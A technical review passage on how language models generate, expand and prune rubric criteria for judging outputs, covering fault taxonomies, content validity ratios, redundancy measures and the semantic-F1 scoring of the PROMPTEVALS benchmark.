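Shen and colleagues treat a criterion as too broad if many different answers meet it. A model writes two narrower criteria for each broad criterion, filters remove the poor ones, and the cycle repeats until 15 proposals have failed. On JudgeBench, the average list grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

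They give a mathematical reason for wanting more criteria. Suppose m criteria have equal weight. Let μ be each one's edge, meaning how strongly its verdict leans towards the better answer on average. Let σ² be the variance of the noise in its verdicts, and ρ the correlation between the noise of any two criteria. Under some assumptions about the noise, they show that

P(wrong choice) ≤ exp(−mμ² / (2σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]))

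If the criteria are independent, ρ is zero and the bound keeps shrinking as m grows. If they overlap, m criteria are equivalent to only m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent ones. When ρ is 0.2, seven criteria are equivalent to 3.2 independent ones and 20 to 4.2, and no number of criteria can be equivalent to more than five. A criterion that tends to favour the worse answer has a negative edge and shifts the total towards that answer, which is the reason to remove it.

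The bound applies to a judge that adds up points. Adding a check to a set of assertions can raise the false failure rate but cannot lower it, even if the check is informative on average.

In one of the paper's examples, a user wants an email selling website speed optimisation, as short as possible and focused on money. The first list has seven criteria, including a limit of 100 words. The final list has 30, but a vague item about concise language has replaced the word limit, and the new criteria require an analogy, a case study, statistics, a free audit and details of techniques such as caching. Adding up points for these criteria might still rank two emails sensibly, but using them as assertions would reject almost any email short enough to satisfy the user.

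Narrower criteria can also miss obvious requirements. In another example, the model must answer a legal multiple-choice question by writing the letter of its answer five times in a row. Neither the first list of six criteria nor the final list of ten checks for this, although a line of code could. Rereading the prompt for instructions the criteria don't cover, as in the *PROMPTEVALS* adding pass, is meant to catch such omissions.

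To find missing criteria, Li and colleagues first collect draft criteria from different models, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, because each model overlooks different things, and have a model merge them. They then show a model two of the highest-scoring answers and ask what separates an excellent answer from an exceptional one. This might turn a check that code is correct into a check that it handles an edge case in time proportional to the size of the input.

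To test the steps, they trained a 14-billion-parameter model with each version of the rubrics as the reward and measured it on two medical tests, HealthBench and LLMEval-Med.

| Steps included | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| One model, simple request | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| Plus a sample answer and rules for good criteria | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| Plus merged drafts from several models | 65.0 | 75.6 |
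| Plus harder criteria | 66.2 | 79.5 |

Every step raises the score on both tests, but a trained model's score is indirect evidence of how good the criteria are. Li and colleagues also report no repeated training runs. The largest late gain is uncertain too. In another comparison in the paper, what appears to be the same final model scores 75.3 on LLMEval-Med instead of 79.5, a difference larger than the gain from the harder criteria.

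Harder criteria are useful in training, because a model can't learn any more from a set of criteria once it passes all of them. They are less suitable for assertions, because a check that requires exceptional answers, which the developer didn't ask for, will reject outputs that are good enough.

Tkachenko and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on adding. GPT-5.1 wrote five drafts for each question, and they kept the one that best separated a strong model's answers from a weak model's. They then searched for missing criteria in four ways:

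- Gap filling takes useful criteria from the four rejected drafts.
- The prompt check breaks the prompt into separate requirements and adds any that the list covers only partly or not at all.
- Negative probing has a model write bad answers that the list might fail to catch. A reviewing model, which sees the task and the answer but not the list, points out faults, and another call turns these into criteria.
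- Completeness probing has a model write an answer that meets every criterion on the list. A reviewing model then looks for anything a good answer would still need.

They tested the resulting lists on four sets of questions for which experts had written rubrics. For each question, they scored eight answers from different models, once with the generated list and once with the expert rubric, and calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means that both sets of scores rank the answers in the same order.

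| After each step of the first round | Criteria per list | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five drafts | 20.6 | 0.359 |
| Best draft | 20.6 | 0.364 |
| Gap filling | 23.9 | 0.362 |
| Prompt check | 24.6 | 0.362 |
| Negative probing | 28.3 | 0.388 |
| Completeness probing | 31.0 | 0.395 |
| Removing | 26.7 | 0.408 |

The prompt check is the closest equivalent to the *PROMPTEVALS* adding pass, and it made no difference on average. It added only 0.7 criteria per list, probably because GPT-5.1's drafts were long and had already been supplemented with criteria from one another, so they covered nearly everything in the prompt. GPT-4o's first lists were about a third as long and missed 1.35 criteria each. Rereading the prompt therefore seems to help less with a newer model and a longer draft.

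Probing revealed faults that rereading the prompt did not. For the financial template, negative probing might produce a summary with four polite, accurate highlights, all from one trivial row of the table. This summary would pass all four criteria that survived in the illustration above, but a reviewer would probably object to it. The objection could become a criterion for how much of the table the highlights must cover, which would restore the lost requirement for important points in a checkable form.

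Tkachenko and colleagues also tried having a model compare sample answers with an expert's answer and turn the differences into criteria. The new criteria tended to require the expert's particular choices, so they risked penalising valid alternatives.

### Removing criteria that mislead

Vir and colleagues had GPT-4o judge each criterion by reading it. Shen and colleagues and Tkachenko and colleagues also test criteria on answers. Both assume that a stronger model usually writes better answers than a much weaker one, so a criterion that the weaker model meets more often is suspect. In *Rubricon*, the edge of a criterion c is

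e(c) = (pass rate of the stronger model's answers) − (pass rate of the weaker model's answers)

Tkachenko and colleagues use five answers from GPT-5.1 and three from Llama 3.1 8B, and have a judge check each answer three times. They remove any criterion that has an edge below −0.10 or that a model labels shallow, meaning that an evasive or weak answer could meet it.

This helped on a HealthBench question about a friend who has a swollen throat and trouble breathing after eating peanuts. At first, the generated list's scores for the eight answers had a correlation of 0.613 with the physicians' scores. Gap filling added four criteria, and the correlation fell to 0.420. One of the four required that the answer not describe the condition as definitely anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed this criterion because it wrote that the condition was anaphylaxis, while Gemini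 2.5 Flash passed because it wrote that it could be. This was enough to move Gemini's answer ahead of Claude's, although the physicians' rubric scored Claude's higher. The removal step then deleted that criterion and six others, and the correlation rose to 0.925.

The edge test can delete a good criterion when the stronger model violates it more often than the weaker one. Suppose GPT-5.1 lists six or seven highlights in two of its five financial summaries, while the weaker model always stops at five. The limit of five then has an edge of 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4, so the test deletes it, even though it is the most precise criterion in the template. Shen and colleagues warn that their own filter, which works in a similar way, has this problem. They treat the filter as a rough safeguard and recommend turning it off or replacing it where people may prefer brevity, caution or a refusal.

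Removing shallow criteria is also riskier for assertions than for rankings. In the peanut example, the shallow items included a rule against reassuring the user that the situation is safe to manage at home. Tkachenko and colleagues argue that some of the deleted rules don't help compare answers, since every sample answer passed them, and that future models are unlikely to break them. But a developer whose product answers a hundred thousand health questions would want to know if even one reply broke such a rule.

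Removing criteria can also hide a weak judge's errors. For a question about lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, one criterion required that any mention of the drug's status as an essential medicine be correct. GPT-5.2's answer didn't mention this status, so the criterion didn't apply, but the judge failed the answer on it anyway. Deleting the criterion removed the error, but rewording it or using a better judge would have done the same and kept the check.

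Duplicates are harder to remove than misleading criteria. Tkachenko and colleagues had models flag duplicates in several calls. Deleting everything that any call flagged also removed distinct criteria, while deleting only what every call flagged left some duplicates, and neither approach consistently improved the lists. The filter in *Rethinking Rubric Generation* prompts a model to reject a new criterion if an existing one covers at least 70% of its meaning, but the final list for the sales email still has two items about search rankings. Vir and colleagues found that small models trained on their filtered lists occasionally wrote near-duplicates, such as one criterion against ambiguity and another in favour of unambiguous language.

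### Which pass earns its cost

Tkachenko and colleagues ran the adding and removing steps twice, which allows a rough comparison. The figures below are changes in correlation with the expert rubrics. ProfBench covers finance, consulting and physics; PRBench covers finance and law; and ACE covers everyday consumer questions.

| Test | Adding, round 1 | Removing, round 1 | Adding, round 2 | Removing, round 2 |
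|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (1,704 tasks) | +0.021 | +0.011 | +0.001 | +0.016 |
| PRBench (656 tasks) | +0.065 | +0.014 | 0.000 | +0.016 |
| ACE (80 tasks) | +0.024 | −0.022 | 0.000 | +0.031 |
| ProfBench (28 tasks) | +0.013 | +0.047 | −0.031 | +0.050 |
| Average | +0.031 | +0.013 | −0.008 | +0.028 |

The first round of adding criteria helped on all four tests, but the second didn't help much on any of them. Removing criteria helped in seven cases out of eight. The exception was on ACE, where the change was smaller than the standard error of the scores, about 0.04. The standard error on ProfBench is about 0.08, so even the large changes there are weak evidence. Adding helped more than removing on PRBench and slightly less on HealthBench, the two big tests.

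These gains are not independent, because removing criteria partly undoes damage from adding them, as in the peanut example. Tkachenko and colleagues did not report what happens when the removing step runs on a first draft, without the adding step. Shen and colleagues didn't test their splitting and filtering separately either. With equal weights, the two steps together raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 66.8% to 70.0% on JudgeBench, a difference of only 11 pairs. The gain on PPE, from 64.7% to 71.2%, is much more reliable because that test has many more pairs.

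Even after refinement, the lists of criteria rank answers only loosely as experts would. After two rounds, the average correlation in *Rubricon* was 0.428, compared with 0.393 for the method of Shen and colleagues. On a separate test of human preferences, the two methods scored 59.8% and 58.7%, which is too close to show which is better.

Each *PROMPTEVALS* pass takes one model call. GPT-4o took 8.7 seconds on average to write a list, so two more passes might add less than 20 seconds. That could annoy a developer who changes the template every few minutes, but it hardly matters for a template that will run thousands of times. Testing a list of 31 criteria in the *Rubricon* way takes 31 × 8 × 3 = 744 short judgements. Removing the bad criteria then shortens the list by about four. If a judge checks each criterion on every output, the shorter list saves as many judgements as the testing used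 after about 170 outputs.

Skipping the removal step creates more work in the long run. Tkachenko and colleagues pooled the criteria from all five drafts, duplicates included. This gave a correlation of 0.402, almost as good as a full round of adding and removing, but with 103 criteria per list instead of 27. Checking a live output against the longer list would take 76 more judgements each time.

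For assertions, the removing pass is the one most worth running. It was useful in both rounds of *Rubricon*, and it leaves fewer criteria to check in every later run. It also matters more for assertions because a bad criterion that would only blur a ranking would, as an assertion, reject good outputs. Removal can also delete a developer's real requirements unnoticed, so the request should include a line asking the model to list what it removed and why. An adding pass in which the model only rereads the template is worth one call in case something was missed, though a recent model may find little to add. One round of adding criteria based on faults in actual answers is worth more, provided that a removing pass follows it.

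## Whether a model can recognise a bad criterion

A pass that removes criteria only helps if the model can tell which ones are bad. The *PROMPTEVALS* audits counted the faults that remained in the final lists, so they can't show how many good criteria GPT-4o deleted. A more direct test is to damage good lists on purpose and ask a model what is wrong with them. *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) drew up a taxonomy of the ways a rubric can fail, then ran this test on 60 rubrics.

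### Nine faults

Three experts annotated 85 rubrics in four rounds. In the first round they wrote down what was wrong with each rubric, and GPT-5.2 grouped their complaints into candidate faults. The experts revised the groups after every round and stopped when further rubrics produced no new faults. An earlier version of the paper listed eight faults, and the October 2026 version lists nine. The examples below are invented for the financial template.

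| Fault | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | Nothing defines the judgement | "The summary is insightful" |
| Ungrounded verification | Demands a fact-check but gives nothing to check against | "All growth rates are correct" |
| Non-atomic | Bundles several requirements | "At most five highlights, in a neutral tone, from the table only" |
| Missing criteria | No criterion covers a requirement | No rule about using only the table |
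| Rigid | Stricter than the prompt | "Every highlight starts with a percentage" |
| Redundant criteria | Scores the same thing twice | "Professional tone" and "businesslike language" |
| Hackability | Rewards a surface feature | "Contains the phrase 'according to the table'" |
| Misaligned | Grades something else | "Recommends whether to buy the shares" |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor points outweigh the main one | Ten points for tone, one for accuracy |

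Subjective language, ungrounded verification and bundling make a criterion hard to validate. The other six faults make the list of criteria measure the wrong thing, even if graders apply it consistently. Weighting matters only in rubrics that add up points.

The taxonomy has rules for borderline cases. "Professional" stops being subjective once the criterion explains it, for instance as no slang and no exclamation marks. Two criteria aren't redundant merely because one is a precondition of the other, so a rubric can keep both "valid JSON" and "has the required keys". (A developer choosing a small set of running checks might still drop the first, since output that isn't valid JSON fails the second anyway.)

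The nine faults don't include contradiction between criteria, which may be the worst fault for assertions. A list with both "no more than five highlights" and "at least six highlights" would reject every output.

Other prompts define a bad criterion differently. *EvoRubric* (2026) has a model review medical criteria for six errors, including rewards for length alone and advice so general that it fits almost any question. The prompt that Tkachenko and colleagues use to find shallow criteria treats most prohibitions as faults. Its example of a bad criterion is "Does not fabricate data", and it recommends testing whether the response uses the specific values provided. By that standard, the rule to use only the table is a poor criterion. An empty summary would pass it, but that does no harm in a set of assertions if another check catches empty summaries. A model therefore needs to know how the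 developer will use a criterion to judge it properly.

### Planting faults and looking for them

Experts wrote the 60 rubrics for professional tasks, such as reviewing how ambulance crews handled heart attacks, and for command-line programming tasks. Qi and colleagues made 720 damaged versions of these rubrics. In the main comparison, they randomly selected half of a rubric's criteria and had a model rewrite them to show one fault, leaving the rest unchanged. When the fault was missing criteria, they deleted the selected criteria instead.

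They measured 17 signals on each version, such as the number of criteria, their average relevance and their overlap. A simple classifier then predicted the planted fault from the changes in these signals. For comparison, they asked a frontier model to identify the fault by reading the rubric.

| | Classifier using the signals | Frontier model reading the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Named the planted fault | 75.0% | 56.7% |
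| Found ungrounded verification | 78% | 0 of 60 |
| Recognised a sound rubric as sound | – | 18% |

The comparison favours the classifier, which uses the difference between the damaged rubric and the original, while the frontier model sees only the damaged rubric, as a developer would. Deleting half of the criteria removes about seven on average, which anyone who knows the original length will notice. Some signals would still be useful without the original. For example, about 87% of the time, a randomly chosen undamaged rubric has a higher average on a measure of how essential its criteria are than a randomly chosen hackable one. No such signal helps detect missing criteria, because the remaining ones look normal.

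The 18% figure suggests that a model asked to find faults will usually report one. A developer who ran such a review on ten good lists could expect complaints about eight of them, and deleting every criterion the model complained about would remove good ones. But the lists were called "sound" only because nobody had planted a fault in them. One of the signals counts criteria rated as bad, and this count fell when Qi and colleagues deleted criteria at random, so the original lists must have contained some. A few of the model's apparent false alarms may therefore have been correct.

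The failure on ungrounded verification is harder to excuse. A criterion with this fault still looks sensible, since "all growth rates are correct" describes something the developer wants, but it doesn't specify which rows to compare or how much rounding to allow. A developer can catch such criteria by hand by looking for words such as "correct" and "accurate", then write down what the judge should compare the output with. The judge also has to receive that material, because even a carefully worded criterion about the figures is ungrounded if the judge sees the summary without the table.

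Planted faults may be more blatant than natural ones, because a model wrote them to fit a definition. The earlier version of the paper tested GPT-5.2 on 50 real rubrics that experts had labelled. GPT-5.2's F1 score was 0.86 for subjective language, 0.75 for misaligned or rigid criteria, 0.64 for redundancy, 0.44 for ungrounded verification and zero for hackability. Even the 0.86 may be barely better than flagging every rubric, which would have scored 0.84 if subjective language was as common in the test set as elsewhere in that version, where about 73% of rubrics had it.

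### How essential the criteria are

The most informative signal for several faults is the content validity ratio (CVR), which C. H. Lawshe devised in 1975 for job tests. Each member of a panel rates an item as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. If N is the size of the panel and nₑ the number who choose "essential", then

CVR = (nₑ − N/2) / (N/2)

The ratio is 1 if everyone considers the item essential, 0 if half do, and −1 if nobody does. Suppose five raters assess the financial criteria:

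| Criterion | "Essential" ratings | CVR |
|---|---|---|
| No more than five highlights | 5 | 1.0 |
| Uses only information in the table | 5 | 1.0 |
| Professional, neutral tone | 4 | 0.6 |
| No highlight repeated in other words | 3 | 0.2 |

The average CVR is 0.7. If someone replaces the second criterion with "contains the phrase 'according to the table'" and only one rater considers that essential, the new criterion's CVR is −0.6 and the average drops to 0.3.

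With five raters, the ratio for a single criterion is coarse. Lawshe's table of minimum values requires all five to call an item essential, which would rule out both the tone rule and the rule against repetition. Averaging the ratio over a whole list gives a steadier figure, and Qi and colleagues mostly use it this way.

The next table lists the main change each planted fault produced when it affected half of the criteria. The sizes are in Cohen's d, which here measures the average change relative to how much the change varied between rubrics. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

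| Planted fault | Main change | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Hackability | Average CVR falls | −2.83 |
| Rigid | Average CVR falls | −2.04 |
| Misaligned | Average CVR falls | −1.85 |
| Redundant criteria | More criteria | +2.30 |
| Missing criteria | Fewer criteria | −2.30 |
| Non-atomic | Fewer criteria; weighted relevance rises | −2.47; +1.50 |
| Subjective language | Relevance dips slightly | Small |
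| Ungrounded verification | Relevance dips slightly | 0.32 at most |

The rise in relevance for bundled criteria is misleading. Suppose raters score the relevance of the four financial criteria at 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, an average of 0.75. A developer merges the table rule (0.9) with the rule against repetition (0.5), and the raters, thinking mainly of the table, score the merged item at 0.9. The average is now 0.83, although the requirements are the same and a failure is harder to interpret. Qi and colleagues found that weighted relevance kept rising as they merged more criteria. They warn that merging can improve any quality measure based on average relevance. A model told to raise such a score could do so by merging criteria without fixing any of them.

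### How much the criteria overlap

To measure overlap in wording, researchers usually convert each criterion into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

For the two-number lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine similarity is 24 / 25 = 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but the calculation is the same.

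A redundancy score sums up the overlap in a whole list. One simple version averages each criterion's similarity to its nearest neighbour:

R = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ≠ᵢ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)

For example, the criteria might be "no more than five highlights", "the list is limited to five items" and the tone rule. If the first two have a similarity of 0.92, and the tone rule's closest match is the highlights rule at 0.30, the score is (0.92 + 0.92 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.71. Removing the duplicate lowers the score to 0.30.

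In *RIFT*, Qi and colleagues found that the redundancy score rose when they planted duplicate criteria, with an effect size of 0.64, but not when they planted other faults. The score was no higher when they duplicated three quarters of the criteria than when they duplicated a quarter. A high score is therefore a reason to look for duplicates but a poor guide to how many there are.

Similar wording doesn't prove that two criteria are redundant. "No more than five highlights" and "no fewer than five highlights" differ by one word but require different things. Criteria can also be redundant when their wording differs. *Synthetic Content Validation of Pediatric Trust Instruments Using Persona-Driven Large Language Models* (Boone, Loban and colleagues, 2026) describes a questionnaire for parents in which one item asked whether the doctor was honest about the child's condition and another asked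 whether the doctor seemed transparent about it. Both items got excellent relevance ratings, but four of seven human experts wanted the first one removed because it repeated the second.

Boone and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to measure similarity itself. When they let it choose a method, its figures differed from the computed values by 0.14 on average. When they told it to follow the exact procedure, the error grew to 0.42, which made the figures useless because the cut-off for a duplicate was 0.90. The model didn't have the right embedding tool, and it sometimes counted words and labelled the result "cosine similarity". Developers who need this number should calculate it in code.

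### Panels of simulated experts

*RIFT* used GPT-5.5 rather than a human panel to rate its criteria. For each task, a model wrote five one-line rater profiles, such as a test coverage analyst or a vice-president of quality governance, and GPT-5.5 rated every criterion once under each profile. The profiles were based only on the task, so the rubric couldn't influence them. Qi and colleagues repeated part of the scoring with two Claude models and a Gemini model. The CVR for hackable, rigid and misaligned rubrics fell by similar amounts, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-5.5, though it may still depend on what language models in general rate as essential.

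*Comparing Human Expertise and Large Language Models Embeddings in Content Validity Assessment* (2025) takes the more traditional approach of judging an automated procedure against ten psychology graduate students. Boone and colleagues gave their questionnaires to both human and simulated panels, which agreed on whether an item was relevant in 89% to 100% of cases. One round took the simulated experts two hours instead of two weeks. But the humans considered nearly every item relevant, so the test contained few bad items to catch, and a panel that approved everything would also have agreed with the humans most of the time.

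The simulated experts gave higher ratings than the humans in six of eight comparisons, though only one difference was statistically significant. They agreed perfectly in five of the eight, while the humans did so in one. Five profiles that share a model are closer to one opinion repeated than to five independent opinions, so a CVR of 1 from such a panel is weaker evidence than the same figure from five people.

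Clearer wording in a rubric can lead judges to agree on the wrong answer. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model used the explanations of a panel of five judges to rewrite the parts of rubrics they had disagreed on. The judges then agreed with one another more often, but they did not agree more with people.

### Faults in criteria that experts wrote

All of these tests need a trustworthy standard, and criteria written by people are an imperfect one. Qi and colleagues found that 10 of 48 expert rubrics gave more points to items that a panel simulated by a model considered less essential. Some of the ten may reflect the model's mistakes instead of the experts'.

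*Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) applied the earlier eight-fault taxonomy to three medical benchmarks, including HealthBench Professional, which has 1,135 physician-written criteria for 525 conversations. The table gives the share of criteria with each fault and, in the last row, the share of conversations.

| Fault | Flagged by GPT-5.4 | Flagged by most of five models |
|---|---|---|
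| Misaligned or rigid | 65.4% | 55.9% |
| Subjective | 40.7% | 16.4% |
| Non-atomic | 29.6% | 11.3% |
| Ungrounded | 23.3% | 20.6% |
| Missing at least one criterion | 97.7% | 89.1% |

These rates are unreliable because the models disagreed about which criteria were bad. Their average kappa was 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the fault, whereas their kappa was 0.74 to 0.88 when they graded answers against the criteria. Models can evidently apply a criterion consistently without agreeing on whether it is good. The 18% result in *RIFT* is another reason not to conclude that more than half of the physicians' criteria are misaligned or rigid.

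For bundled criteria, Dixit and Hosseini used a better test than asking a model. They split each bundle into parts worth equal points and graded the same answers again. Suppose a criterion gives six points for mentioning at least one of three treatments. An answer that mentions one gets all six points before the split but only two after. If the criterion instead requires all three, an answer that mentions two gets nothing before the split and four points after.

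The scores moved as predicted. With Qwen3.8 27B as the grader, splitting the "at least one" criteria lowered the scores of all six models by 4.0 to 4.5 points out of 100, and splitting the "all" criteria raised them by 1.3 to 2.7. The models' ranking stayed the same. On MentalHealthBench, where over half of the "at least one" bundles are penalties, splitting everything mostly raised scores.

This shows that bundling affects scores, but not that the physicians were wrong to bundle, as Dixit and Hosseini also note. Splitting the assertion "neutral in tone and at most five highlights" into two checks leaves the overall verdict unchanged and shows which requirement failed. But splitting "mentions a total or a percentage change" would require both and reject good summaries that mention only one. A removing pass that splits every bundle it finds would introduce this error.

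Some physician-written criteria are indisputably wrong. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations for Japan, and more than a third of the problems corrected during quality control came from the original rubrics. One criterion deducts eight points for telling a user how to prepare for an ambulance crew, which is good advice. Another reads, in full, "Uses heavily technical terms like." A third gives ten points for "incorrectly" stating that a herbal mix can't definitely cure migraines, although the statement is correct.

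GPT-5.5 drafted the Japanese criteria and mostly added detail, while physicians deleted, split and reweighted criteria. This is weak evidence of what the model could recognise, because its instructions were to translate or adapt every criterion and leave the points unchanged. It did flag five cases for human attention, and in four of them a physician later deleted or revised the criterion.

The physicians were not consistent at spotting faults either. Two of them reviewed each case after a specialist had revised it. They raised 68 objections to 65 criteria, so at most three criteria drew objections from both reviewers. The overlap was low partly because few obvious faults remained by then. In contrast, the three annotators in the earlier version of *RIFT*, who had worked out their definitions together, reached an average kappa of 0.64. Shared rules with examples seem to help people, and a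 prompt that asks a model to remove bad criteria could include them too.

In one case the model flagged a fault before the specialist did. A woman taking an antidepressant after childbirth asked how to feel less groggy. The original rubric gave seven points for suggesting that she split or skip a dose, and took away ten for recommending such changes without consulting her psychiatrist. GPT-5.5 flagged the conflict, but the specialist accepted the draft with both criteria. A reviewer did not ask for the seven points to become a penalty until the next round.

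## Scoring generated criteria against a model-made reference list

To compare models that write criteria, researchers usually score each model's list against a reference list for the same task. Vir and colleagues turned *PROMPTEVALS* into such a benchmark and trained two small models that scored well above GPT-4o on it. But GPT-4o wrote the reference lists, so a high score shows only that a model's criteria resemble the ones GPT-4o wrote.

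### Who wrote the prompts and who wrote the criteria

The 2,087 prompt templates come from the LangChain Prompt Hub, a public collection where developers share prompts for others to run or modify. Vir and colleagues took a snapshot of it in May 2024 and kept templates that described a task and had placeholders for data. They left out trivial ones, such as one that only told the model to be a helpful assistant. The median template is 191 tokens long, where a token is a word or part of a word. General-purpose chatbots are the largest group, at 8.7%, followed by question answering, workflow automation and summarisation. The researchers were surprised to find 29 templates about horse racing and double-checked them.

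Developers wrote the prompts, but GPT-4o wrote the 12,623 criteria, about six per template, in the three passes described earlier. In their abstract, Vir and colleagues describe both as "sourced from developers". They acknowledge that criteria written this way may miss what a developer intended, and that working with each template's developer would be better.

About 60% of the templates went into a training set and 20% into a validation set, leaving 419 for the test set. People can modify one another's prompts on the Hub, so the test set may contain near-copies of training templates, and the paper's cleaning steps don't include a search for them. Copies would probably be most common in a narrow subject like horse racing. The trained models average 0.82 on the horse racing templates, the same as on the whole test set, so there is no sign of an advantage there.

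### Semantic precision, recall and F1

The same criterion can have many wordings, so counting exact matches would be too harsh. The benchmark instead converts each criterion into an embedding with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large model and measures cosine similarity. Let r₁, …, rₙ be the n reference criteria and p₁, …, pₘ the m predicted ones. Then:

Semantic recall = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(rᵢ, pⱼ)

Semantic precision = (1/m) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(rᵢ, pⱼ)

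Semantic F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is the average similarity between each reference criterion and the closest predicted one, so it falls when the predicted list leaves something out. Precision is the average similarity between each predicted criterion and the closest reference one, so it falls when the predicted list contains something unrelated to the reference criteria.

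The paper swaps the labels for the two list lengths, defining the divisor for recall as the number of predicted criteria and the divisor for precision as the number of reference criteria. The formulas above use the intended definitions, which are clear from the paper's explanation beside its formulas.

Suppose the reference list for the financial template has three criteria and a model predicts two. The similarities below are invented.

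| Reference criterion | "The summary stops at five points" | "The language is businesslike" | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more than five highlights | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Professional, neutral tone | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Uses only information in the table | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Recall is (0.80 + 0.70 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.60. Precision is (0.80 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.75, and F1 is 0.67. With the paper's labels, recall would be 1.80 / 2 = 0.90, even though the list misses one of the three requirements.

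The missing requirement still adds 0.30 to the sum, because most pairs of sentences about a model's output have something in common. A list with no correct criteria would therefore score well above zero, and an F1 of 0.67 doesn't mean that two thirds of the criteria are correct.

The next table changes the predicted list in three ways.

| Change to the predicted list | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
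| None | 0.750 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| Repeats the limit of five in other words, again with a similarity of 0.80 | 0.767 | 0.600 | 0.673 |
| Repeats it ten times | 0.792 | 0.600 | 0.683 |
| Adds "mentions the largest change in the table", with a similarity of 0.40 to the table rule | 0.633 | 0.633 | 0.633 |

The duplicates raise the score slightly because they match the reference better than the average prediction does. A duplicate lowers precision only if it matches worse than average. The last row adds a useful criterion, which would check whether the output meets the template's request for important highlights, but the score falls because the reference list contains nothing similar.

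Vir and colleagues also report the number of criteria in each list, which would reveal ten duplicates but probably not just one. Dhole's separate count of overlapping pairs would probably reveal even one duplicate, because one of the three pairs in the second row of the table would count as redundant.

### The published scores

| Model | Semantic F1 | Criteria per template | Seconds per list |
|---|---|---|---|
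| Llama 3 8B, trained on *PROMPTEVALS* | 0.824 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| Mistral 7B, trained on *PROMPTEVALS* | 0.820 | 6.3 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o, single pass | 0.681 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| Mistral 7B, no special training | 0.409 | 14.5 | – |
| Llama 3 8B, no special training | 0.361 | 28.2 | – |
| Reference lists | – | 6.0 | – |

The trained models beat GPT-4o by about 0.14, or 14 points on a 100-point scale. The abstract reports an average relative gain of 20.93% (0.824 is 21% more than 0.681), although the separate gains in the paper, 20.43% and 21.03%, average 20.73%. The 14-point difference is more useful because relative gains are hard to interpret on a scale where even a useless list scores well above zero.

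Part of the gap between the trained and untrained models may come from formatting. In a sample of 25 templates, nearly all of the lists from untrained Llama had errors such as missing brackets or several lists in one reply, and some replies broke off mid-sentence. The paper doesn't explain how the scoring program split such replies into criteria.

The gain in speed is useful in practice. GPT-4o's three passes would take about 26 seconds, ten times as long as the trained Mistral model. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the small models ran on two dedicated processors and GPT-4o ran on OpenAI's servers. Training each small model took less than an hour on two A100 graphics processors with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

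These scores are dated, since all the models in the table are from 2023 or 2024. There appear to be no published scores for newer models on this test set, although later work such as *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a collection of prompts found in code, cites the dataset.

### What the trained models learned

The small models were trained on GPT-4o's reference lists for 1,252 templates, then tested against lists that GPT-4o had written in the same way for other templates. A high score therefore shows that they imitate GPT-4o's workflow well on unfamiliar templates, but it can't show that the criteria are correct or that a developer would want them.

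The test cannot detect any bias in the workflow. If the pass that removes requirements tends to delete those about importance, the trained models learn to omit them, and their scores don't drop because the test lists omit them too. GPT-4o in a single pass might keep such a requirement and score lower on precision as a result.

Imitating the style of the reference lists may also raise the score. In the paper's example of a high-scoring list, every criterion starts with "Output must" and ends with its type name, such as `structured_output`. If the scoring program embedded the whole string, a model trained to write the same phrases and labels would gain similarity without writing better criteria. The effect could be large, since random examples produced most of the gain in similarity in Dhole's HealthBench experiment. Vir and colleagues don't report a test in which GPT-4o was given a few reference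 lists as examples, which would have shown how much of the 14 points comes from style.

They also don't report the results of having GPT-4o repeat all three passes on the test templates. Two runs would produce somewhat different lists, and the similarity between them would give a realistic ceiling for the trained models' scores. If it were 0.85, for example, the trained models' lists would be almost as close to the reference lists as two runs of the workflow are to each other.

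The trained models can still be useful. The audit of the reference lists found few faults, so a developer who would accept GPT-4o's three-pass list can get a similar one from a trained model in about three seconds. The benchmark is much less suitable for deciding whether a current model writes better criteria than GPT-4o did in 2024, because a model that found a genuine requirement missing from the reference list would lose points, as in the last row of the example.

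### Opposites and changed numbers

A score based on embeddings may barely change when "at most five highlights" is replaced with "at least five highlights", because embeddings depend heavily on shared wording.

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, gives the example of a headline about polar bear DNA helping to fight obesity. Eight of nine embedding models rated the headline as closer to its negation than to a paraphrase, and the ninth rated the two as equally close. The results were less extreme on a large set of sentences. In 77% of cases, the models rated a sentence as closer to one that people had judged almost equivalent than to its negation. When people had judged the other sentence only roughly similar, the models rated the negation as closer about half the time.

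Embedding models also have trouble with numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 of them on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company. Each model had to score the question as closer to a correct answer with a 20% stake than to an otherwise identical answer with a 5% stake. Average accuracy was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, a smaller relative of the model used for the *PROMPTEVALS* score, got 52.7% on the main version of the test.

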